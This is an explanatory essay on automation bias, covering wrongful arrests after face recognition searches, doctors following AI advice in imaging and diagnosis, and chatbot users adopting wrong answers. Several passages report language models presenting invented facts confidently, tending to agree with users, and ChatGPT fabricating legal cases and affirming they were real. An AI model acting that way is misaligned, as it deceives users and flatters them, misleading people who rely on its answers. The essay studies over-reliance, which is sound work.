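A face recognition search can lead to an arrest, whereas a judge sees a risk score for someone the police have already arrested. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people whom American police have arrested since 2019 after a search pointed to the wrong person, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Software made the first mistake in these cases, but officers could have caught it before making an arrest.

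### What a search returns

Police start with a picture of an unknown person, often a frame from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with every face on file and gives each comparison a similarity score. Some systems list every face that scores above a threshold, while others list a fixed number of the highest-scoring faces. Italy's police use a system of the second kind. It searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity, with a percentage next to each (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026, *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*).

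Such a list is an investigative lead, meaning it suggests people worth looking into. It can't identify anyone, because it contains 50 names whether or not the culprit is on file.

A threshold doesn't solve this problem. For example, a hypothetical system that holds 10 million faces and wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons would produce about 10 false candidates per search. If the culprit is on file and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 people on the list. If he isn't on file, the list looks much the same, but all of the roughly 10 people on it are innocent.

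Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that modern systems can limit false matches to one per million while missing fewer than 1% of true matches, but only with images of the quality that governments use for identity checks. Larger databases produce more false candidates. The Florida system that police in Jacksonville search holds about 40 million photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Even at that error rate, a search of it would produce about 40 false matches.

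An "85% match" means that two faces score 85 on the software's own similarity scale. This is easy to misread as an 85% chance that they belong to the same person, but several innocent people can score that high in one search.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

According to WXYZ, a man stole $3,800 worth of watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit in October 2018, and police had a grainy image from a security camera. Detroit police sent a picture to the state police, whose search returned the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb. The state police report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead and did not give probable cause, the level of evidence American police need for an arrest. The warning had little effect, as with the warnings that judges receive with risk scores.

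Detectives put Williams's photo in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She picked Williams, but she hadn't been there during the theft and knew the thief only from the video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant. Williams later sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

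In January 2020 officers arrested Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for 30 hours in an overcrowded jail where he had to sleep on a cement floor, Metro Times reported. When detectives showed him a picture of the thief, he held it up next to his face so they could see the difference. One of them said the computer must have got it wrong, although by then a witness had picked Williams out, a detective had asked for a warrant and a magistrate had approved it.

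### How a line-up repeats the software's mistake

The contractor had compared Williams's photo with the same video the software had used, so she could easily make the same mistake, even though her choice looked like a second piece of evidence.

A line-up can go wrong in a similar way even if the witness saw the crime. It protects an innocent suspect only if he looks no more like the culprit than the others in it do. But a face recognition search picks someone out of millions because he looks like the culprit. Police then choose the other photos for their resemblance to him rather than to the culprit, as the ACLU pointed out in a Florida lawsuit that Reason quotes. So an innocent suspect may well be the closest match in the line-up to the face the witness remembers.

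A magistrate who hears that a computer and a witness both picked the same man will probably overestimate the evidence against him, because both picked him for the same resemblance to the culprit. Suppose witnesses pick someone from half of six-person line-ups that don't include the culprit. If they choose at random, an innocent suspect has a 1 in 12 chance of being picked. If he looks so much like the culprit that four in five of the witnesses who pick someone choose him, his chance rises to 2 in 5.

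Detroit's settlement with Williams, signed in June 2024, addresses this directly. The city paid him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The ACLU of Michigan lists the main changes to police practice:

- Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.
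- They may not hold a line-up based only on such a result. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

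The rule about line-ups matters most, because it makes police look for other evidence before they show a witness the look-alike. Detroit had already begun to tighten its rules in August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking. The police chief announced that officers would need other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

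### Skipped checks

In 2025 The Washington Post examined records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 of them had arrested people after a face recognition result without independent evidence against them. In most of these cases, officers broke their own department's rules. One officer called an unverified result a "100% match".

Jacksonville police arrested Jalil Richardson after face recognition software rated him an 85% match for a man who had sold a stolen car in April 2025. Richardson lived 400 miles away in North Carolina, and a simple check of his time cards would have shown that he was at work during the sale. According to Reason, the only other investigative step on record was a photo line-up, which officers showed to a witness and the witness's brother. Police held Richardson for 86 days before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He said he lost his job,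 his home and custody of two of his children as a result.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it was wrong to assume the technology had been the deciding factor. In 2025, reporters had asked its sheriff, T.K. Waters, about Robert Dillon. Officers had arrested Dillon on suspicion of trying to abduct a child after a search based on grainy footage, though he lived 300 miles away. Waters said that if an officer offered him a face recognition result as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". Some months later, his office's software led to Richardson's arrest, even though the people in charge knew that a result wasn't probable cause.

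Other departments also defend their conduct. The sheriff's office that runs the Florida database says that results are never "matches" and that officers must investigate independently. In November 2026, police in Fargo, North Dakota, were facing a $10 million lawsuit over a woman's arrest after a false match and denied wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face recognition software.

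The ACLU's figure is a minimum, since people who never learned that police had used the software can't report it. We also can't use it to work out how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because there is no national count of how many searches police ran or how many led them to the right person.

Some officers probably trusted the software too much. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), a report on the Williams case, includes the remark "They thought this was some type of magic". But an officer might also skip an alibi check because he is busy or considers the line-up conclusive. It is hard to tell from case files alone which of these explanations applies.

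Skipping checks is more dangerous after a face recognition search than after an ordinary tip. A neighbour who names a suspect usually knows something else about him, such as where he was that night, but a search of 40 million photographs can return someone whose only connection to the crime is that he looks like the culprit.

### Can people catch false matches?

Police rules rely on an officer to reject the wrong candidates, but most people are bad at comparing strangers' faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested this with software used to detect people applying for Australian passports under a second name. Participants compared an applicant's photo with a list of eight candidates' photos and had to pick the same person or say that none matched. Half the lists included the applicant.

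| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 untrained volunteers | 47.6% |
| 24 passport staff who used the software at work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist face examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraudster. Staff with more years in the job did no better. The examiners' higher score is encouraging, but there were only seven of them, and they may have been good at the task before any training.

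Too much trust in the software doesn't explain these errors well, because the researchers shuffled the candidates, so participants couldn't follow the software's ranking. The choice was hard because the software had picked the most similar faces from more than a million photographs.

Edakoth and colleagues found that false matches become harder to spot as the system becomes stricter. They showed 801 untrained people good-quality pairs of photographs, most of them false matches by commercial systems. People accepted fewer than 10% of the false matches at the loosest setting tested and more than 20% at the strictest. At the higher rate, an officer checking the 10 false candidates in the earlier example would accept about two of them. The strict setting is still better overall, because it produces roughly a hundredth as many false matches and the share that people accept only doubles or triples.

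These participants didn't know what the software had decided. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when people do know. Volunteers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some first read that a computer, or another person, had already judged each pair. When the photographs showed two different people, volunteers wrongly said they were the same:

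- 19% of the time if they saw no earlier judgement,
- 25% of the time if the earlier judgement was "same person",
- 17% of the time if it was "different people".

The earlier judgement made volunteers more likely to agree with it, but no worse at telling faces apart. It had almost the same effect whether they thought it came from a computer or a person, even though more of them said they distrusted people's ability to identify faces. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants also followed the verdict of a supposed human expert. Similarly, civil servants in the Dutch experiments followed an algorithm no more often than an expert. If a detective would believe a colleague's identification just as readily, the computer's apparent objectivity can't explain much of his mistake.

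Telling people to ignore the software may not help. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which participants followed the software's decisions despite being told to disregard them. It also cites evidence that people with the software's help are more accurate on average than people without it, so hiding every result would lose that benefit.

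Similarity scores seem to influence people less than a plain verdict does. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's photo with three innocent candidates, who were randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with 98 looked most like the robber, but were about equally likely to pick any of the three as the culprit. Naser and colleagues also found that showing percentages had no significant overall effect on accuracy, although each of their groups had only 20 people.

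Information about a candidate's past had a stronger effect. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka chose one candidate at random and described him as having committed similar crimes. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% picked him, about twice as many as picked either of the others. The two tasks used different faces, so we can't compare the results exactly. Police often search collections of mugshots, where every candidate has been arrested before, and an officer who looks up a candidate's record may start to see a resemblance.

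### Poor images and unequal error rates

Security cameras often produce dark or blurred pictures. In *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026) measured the effect on face recognition by degrading computer-generated faces and searching for them in a small database. Low resolution most increased how often the software missed people who were in the database. Those misses can also harm innocent people, because a system that always returns 50 candidates will then return 50 wrong ones.

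False matches, however, generally became less common as the images got worse. Cuellar and colleagues tested only one freely available system, with a permissive threshold, and they note that earlier studies found the opposite. The result depends on the threshold, the database and how the researchers degraded the images, so we can't assume that a blurrier picture always produces more false matches.

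Officers may also rely more on the software when the image is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people followed the algorithm's decisions more when masks hid part of the face. Detectives working from a grainy video still have a similar problem, since they can't see the face well enough to dispute a match.

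In Cuellar and colleagues' test, false matches were often more common for Black people, especially Black women. By 2024, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had confirmed seven misidentifications, six of which involved Black people. The difference in false matches may partly explain this, but seven cases are very few, and who is wrongly accused also depends on whom police search for and whose photos they hold.

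More accurate software would prevent some of these arrests, but it would not have stopped Jacksonville police from arresting a supermarket manager in another case. A sex offender had copied two photos from the manager's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Biometric Update reports that the software correctly identified the manager from the photos, and that police arrested him without establishing that he had sent them.

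## Doctors reading images and making diagnoses with AI advice

A radiologist is better placed to reject a computer's mistake than a detective comparing strangers' faces is, because she has trained for years to judge the same kind of images herself. But she can still abandon a correct judgement. Suppose she rightly sees nothing suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The software then marks a harmless shadow as a possible tumour, and she calls the woman back for tests. Researchers call this a negative consultation, in which wrong advice leads someone to replace a correct judgement with a wrong one. In a positive consultation, correct advice leads them to fix a mistake.

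### Counting changes of mind

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of automation bias because it combines the mistakes that software helps doctors fix with the new ones it leads them to make. If doctors fix 30 mistakes and make 10 new ones, their score rises by 20, which hides the new errors. Looking only at cases where the software was wrong is also misleading, because doctors might have got many of those wrong by themselves. A count of negative consultations, where a doctor changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice, leaves out cases the doctor had already got wrong.

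The measure only works if the doctor answers before she sees the advice, because otherwise she may never form a judgement of her own that she could give up.

Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) systematically reviewed the early evidence in *Automation bias*, focusing on healthcare. Most studies found that decision aids improved performance overall, but researchers often overlooked the new errors the aids caused.

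Goddard's own experiment found that computer advice can both prevent and cause prescribing errors. For her doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), 26 British general practitioners chose prescriptions for 20 scenarios each, first alone and then with a computer's advice, which she had made wrong 30% of the time. The advice corrected about 68 of the 520 decisions (13.1%) and turned about 27 (5.2%) from right to wrong, so the share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%.

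If all the improvements came from correct advice, then correct advice fixed about 19% of the decisions it accompanied, and wrong advice spoiled about 17%. At those rates, the software would do more good than harm as long as it was right about half the time. It would have to be right more often to help more accurate doctors, because they make fewer mistakes that it could fix and give more right answers that it could spoil.

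### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists each sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the categories themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

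| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They resisted the AI's wrong suggestions better than the others, but still read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made an image look more suspicious than it was. That kind of mistake usually leads to needless tests rather than a missed cancer.

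The radiologists saw the suggestions while they rated the images, so the experiment can't show how many correct judgements they gave up. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), compared how nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. There were too few readers to conclude that experience gives full protection, and Dratsch's results suggest that it doesn't.

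### Why planted errors can't give the rate of harm

It would be a mistake to infer from the mammogram experiment that AI misleads radiologists in a large share of real cases. The rate of negative consultations in a clinic depends on three quantities:

share of all cases spoiled = *e* × *r* × *f*

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the software is wrong, *r* is the share of those cases that the doctor would have got right alone, and *f* is the share of those right answers that she gives up. Researchers who plant errors in the software's advice choose *e*, and both Dratsch and Goddard set it at 30%, far above what a hospital should accept from screening software.

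In an invented example, doctors working alone would correctly diagnose 80% of the cases the software gets wrong, but would abandon 75% of those correct diagnoses after seeing its advice. If the software is wrong in 30% of cases, its advice turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one in 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 18% of all cases. That share falls to 1.2% if the software is wrong in only 2% of cases.

We can't simply scale the experimental results down this way, though, because the other two quantities may also change. Real software may fail mostly on images that doctors find hard too, which would lower *r*. But *f* may rise when errors are rare, since highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*). Doctors in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong.

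### Estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a working AI model's own mistakes instead of planting errors. Nearly all of their 28 participants were pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, and most had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells in an image that were tumour cells. A common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25%, and if a pathologist sends a sample with too few, the test may miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

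The participants judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with the model's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (7%) were negative consultations, in which a correct estimate became incorrect after wrong advice. That rate is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had found across medical specialties. There were 29 positive consultations, in which the advice led to a correction, so more of the changes that followed the model's advice were harmful than helpful.

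Yet participants' average error was lower when they used the model. It fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The two results are compatible because the average includes improvements that make no difference to the test. If the true figure is 60%, changing an estimate from 75% to 65% improves the average but changes nothing for the patient. Changing an estimate from 27% to 23% barely affects the average but can wrongly rule a sample out.

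The model may not have caused all 38 negative consultations. A pathologist who sees the same image twice may answer 24% one day and 27% the next. No group did both rounds without AI, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether some of the improvement came from seeing the images a second time.

Negative consultations were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference may be due to chance.

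The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has already seen. In participants' final estimates, their own earlier judgement had a weight of 0.55 and the model's estimate had a weight of 0.44. The model's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Giving an adviser about half the weight is sensible when the adviser is as good as oneself, so these weights alone are not evidence of a mistake. The model still influenced participants when its estimate was worse than theirs, but less strongly, so they seem to have had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

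### Diagnoses with a language model

AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) suggests that this may be because advice on images is easier to check. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot, but checking a diagnosis that a language model such as ChatGPT gives in fluent prose may take as much thought as reaching one alone. Sánchez acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation directly.

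In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half the doctors had access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. If over-trust had been the main problem, the doctors using the model should have scored much closer to it. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a newer trial in which AI did improve doctors' diagnoses, whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

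Wrong advice from a language model can also do harm. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

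Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the effect on those cases was about twice as large. The advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

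The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Planted errors are better suited to comparing remedies, since both groups can face the same mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) uses them this way in a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, which tests a prompt meant to make doctors check ChatGPT's advice more carefully.

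Doctors may be no more vulnerable to wrong advice from a machine than from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The supposed source also made little difference to Dutch civil servants and to volunteers comparing faces.

### When sources make a wrong answer convincing

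Developers often try to make language models easier to check by having them cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system, CORA, with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

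The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, shows where they gained and lost.

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Number of decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times. In 17 of these cases, called negative consultations, they followed bad advice from CORA. In the other six, CORA had agreed with their correct first answer. Doctors also kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, so they lost more than three times as many correct answers by ignoring good advice as by following bad advice.

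CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. That doesn't mean they should do so in a clinic, where they can examine the patient and ask questions, while CORA has only the information someone types in.

The sources made a large difference when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right. When doctors thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and a doctor whom CORA had already persuaded may have been quicker to see support in its sources. But telling doctors to check the sources wouldn't have been enough in the second set of cases, because they had already done so and concluded that the wrong answer had support.

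*AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't remove the effect.

### Performance without the software

Doctors who get used to AI may become worse at working without it, much as Bainbridge predicted that plant operators' manual skills would fade. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

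Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, although the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

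The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, for example, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they couldn't rule out every other explanation.

Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a highlight, so they searched less carefully when none could appear. If so, a reminder that the software was off might help, whereas lost skill would require practice. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then have all of them work without it.

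The possible loss of skill has to be weighed against the software's benefits while it is running. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and in another from 20.3% to 29.1%. A hospital that always uses it could therefore still find adenomas in more patients, even if its doctors become worse at finding them unaided. The loss would matter when the software failed or overlooked a growth. Sánchez proposes studying whether regular checks of doctors' unaided performance would make AI use safer.

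### Breast screening in Sweden

In breast screening, software that fails to flag a cancer can make readers more likely to miss it too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so this result doesn't show how often AI causes missed cancers in practice.

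The Swedish MASAI trial provides much better evidence about the overall effect on patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

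Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They compared the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled round or within two years. If using the software had made radiologists complacent enough to miss many more cancers, this number should have gone up.

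| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using AI in their screening programmes.

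There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, but the interval cancer rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the researchers' preset test for accepting AI as no worse, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%. It is not enough to support the university's announcement, which describes the result as fewer missed cancers.

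In the trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier could make treatment easier. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women would have had treatment they didn't need. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis, so it can't show how much the extra detection benefits patients.

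MASAI doesn't rule out automation bias among the radiologists. Some may have dismissed a real tumour because the software hadn't marked it, while others found tumours they would have missed without a mark. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes in judgement and the new way of assigning readers. For a health service choosing between the two methods, that combined effect matters more than the number of negative consultations, but it doesn't help a woman whose radiologist would have found her cancer without the software.

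The result applies to one AI system in one national screening programme, and other medical software can perform far worse. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had little chance of discovering these error rates themselves.

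## Trust in chatbot answers

Chatbots give advice in a form that earlier decision aids didn't use, and they give it to people with no training in the subject. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but an office worker who asks a chatbot whether a contract clause is enforceable may have nothing to compare the answer with.

### How chatbots differ from earlier aids

A chatbot gives written reasons for its advice, while a risk score gives a judge only a number. Okumura (2026) argues in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* that these fluent explanations make the advice more credible. A chatbot also advises on almost any subject in the same voice, so its users often have no established way of checking its answers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models often present invented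 facts as confidently as true ones and tend to agree with the user.

A language model may also give different answers to the same question, even at the setting meant to remove randomness (Liu and Gao, *Trusting the Tool*, 2026). Conflicting answers would warn a user that something was wrong, but a user who asks only once won't see them.

The wording of a question can determine whether a chatbot's answer includes a warning. Okumura gave four recent models statistics about companies adopting AI that showed a correlation but couldn't establish its cause. Each model declined to draw a causal conclusion in at least 92% of its responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in no more than 18% when asked for practical advice. A short prompt to reconsider the causal relationship usually restored the caution. A manager who asks what her company should do is therefore much less likely to see the warning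 than a researcher who asks what the data show, although she may need it more.

Users of the 1960s program ELIZA felt understood by it, but feeling understood by a chatbot may have little to do with taking its advice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people who attributed emotions to an AI system were slightly less likely to take its advice.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

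Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. They used seven puzzles that each tempt people into a particular mistake. In the most famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. A later experiment offered some participants payment and feedback. The table shows how many puzzles people solved in each case, including puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

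| Experiment | No chatbot available | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

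The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. For every 100 puzzles where a wrong chatbot answer was available, participants followed it on about 42, but they solved only about 14 fewer than people working alone. So in roughly two thirds of the cases where they followed it, they would probably have failed anyway.

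Participants with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Some of that increase was justified, because they solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged across cases where the chatbot was right and cases where it was wrong, while people working alone solved 46%. But their confidence rose by about twice as much as their accuracy, and it didn't fall significantly among those who received more wrong answers.

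People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. People who enjoyed effortful thinking also did better on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, partly because they consulted it less. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. This is consistent with trust causing over-reliance, but participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot. In the first two experiments, nobody had told them which of its answers were wrong.

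In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced unaided accuracy from 47% to 33%. People who had opened the chat did not follow wrong answers more often under the limit (72%) than without it (75%).

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20% for the other participants. Shaw and Nave gave payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback may have helped by showing participants that the chatbot made mistakes. In Dietvorst's experiments, seeing the statistical model make mistakes also put people off it.

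But payment and feedback also made people better at solving puzzles alone. When the chatbot was wrong, these participants scored about 19 points lower than they did unaided, and the others scored about 12 points lower. The unaided scores come from only one puzzle per person, so the difference may be noise. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

### Do the results justify the name?

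Shaw and Nave posted the paper in January 2026 as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. They define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides the person's own intuition and deliberation. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone uses a tool, such as a calculator, to help with their own reasoning.

The experiments show that people adopted wrong answers, but not how closely they examined them first. Shaw and Nave classed every wrong answer that someone followed as surrender, even if the participant had worked through the explanation and found it convincing, or had already made the same mistake alone. They also say that surrender is a broader disposition than automation bias, but seven puzzles in one sitting can't establish a lasting disposition. The older term "commission error" describes the results well enough.

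The experiments also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person, so they don't show that people defer to a chatbot because it is a computer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments didn't test whether the chatbot's humanlike manner makes a difference either.

Shaw accepts some of these limits. He told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments are a clean demonstration but don't cover all the ways people use AI, and that he wants to study medical, legal and educational settings next.

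### Invented cases in court

Court filings offer some evidence of how people trust chatbots at work, because they are on record and opposing lawyers have a reason to check them. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes.

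Schwartz told the judge he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, which is good evidence that he wrongly believed they were real. Convenience also played a part, since his firm's legal research service had limited access to federal cases. Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief, mistakenly trusted Schwartz, his colleague for more than 25 years, rather than the chatbot. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He objected especially that they had stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned them.

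The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It listed about 500 by November 2025 and has grown since. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. The count can't show how often chatbot users file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings chatbots helped to write. It also misses errors that are harder to spot, such as a real case that a chatbot has summarised wrongly.

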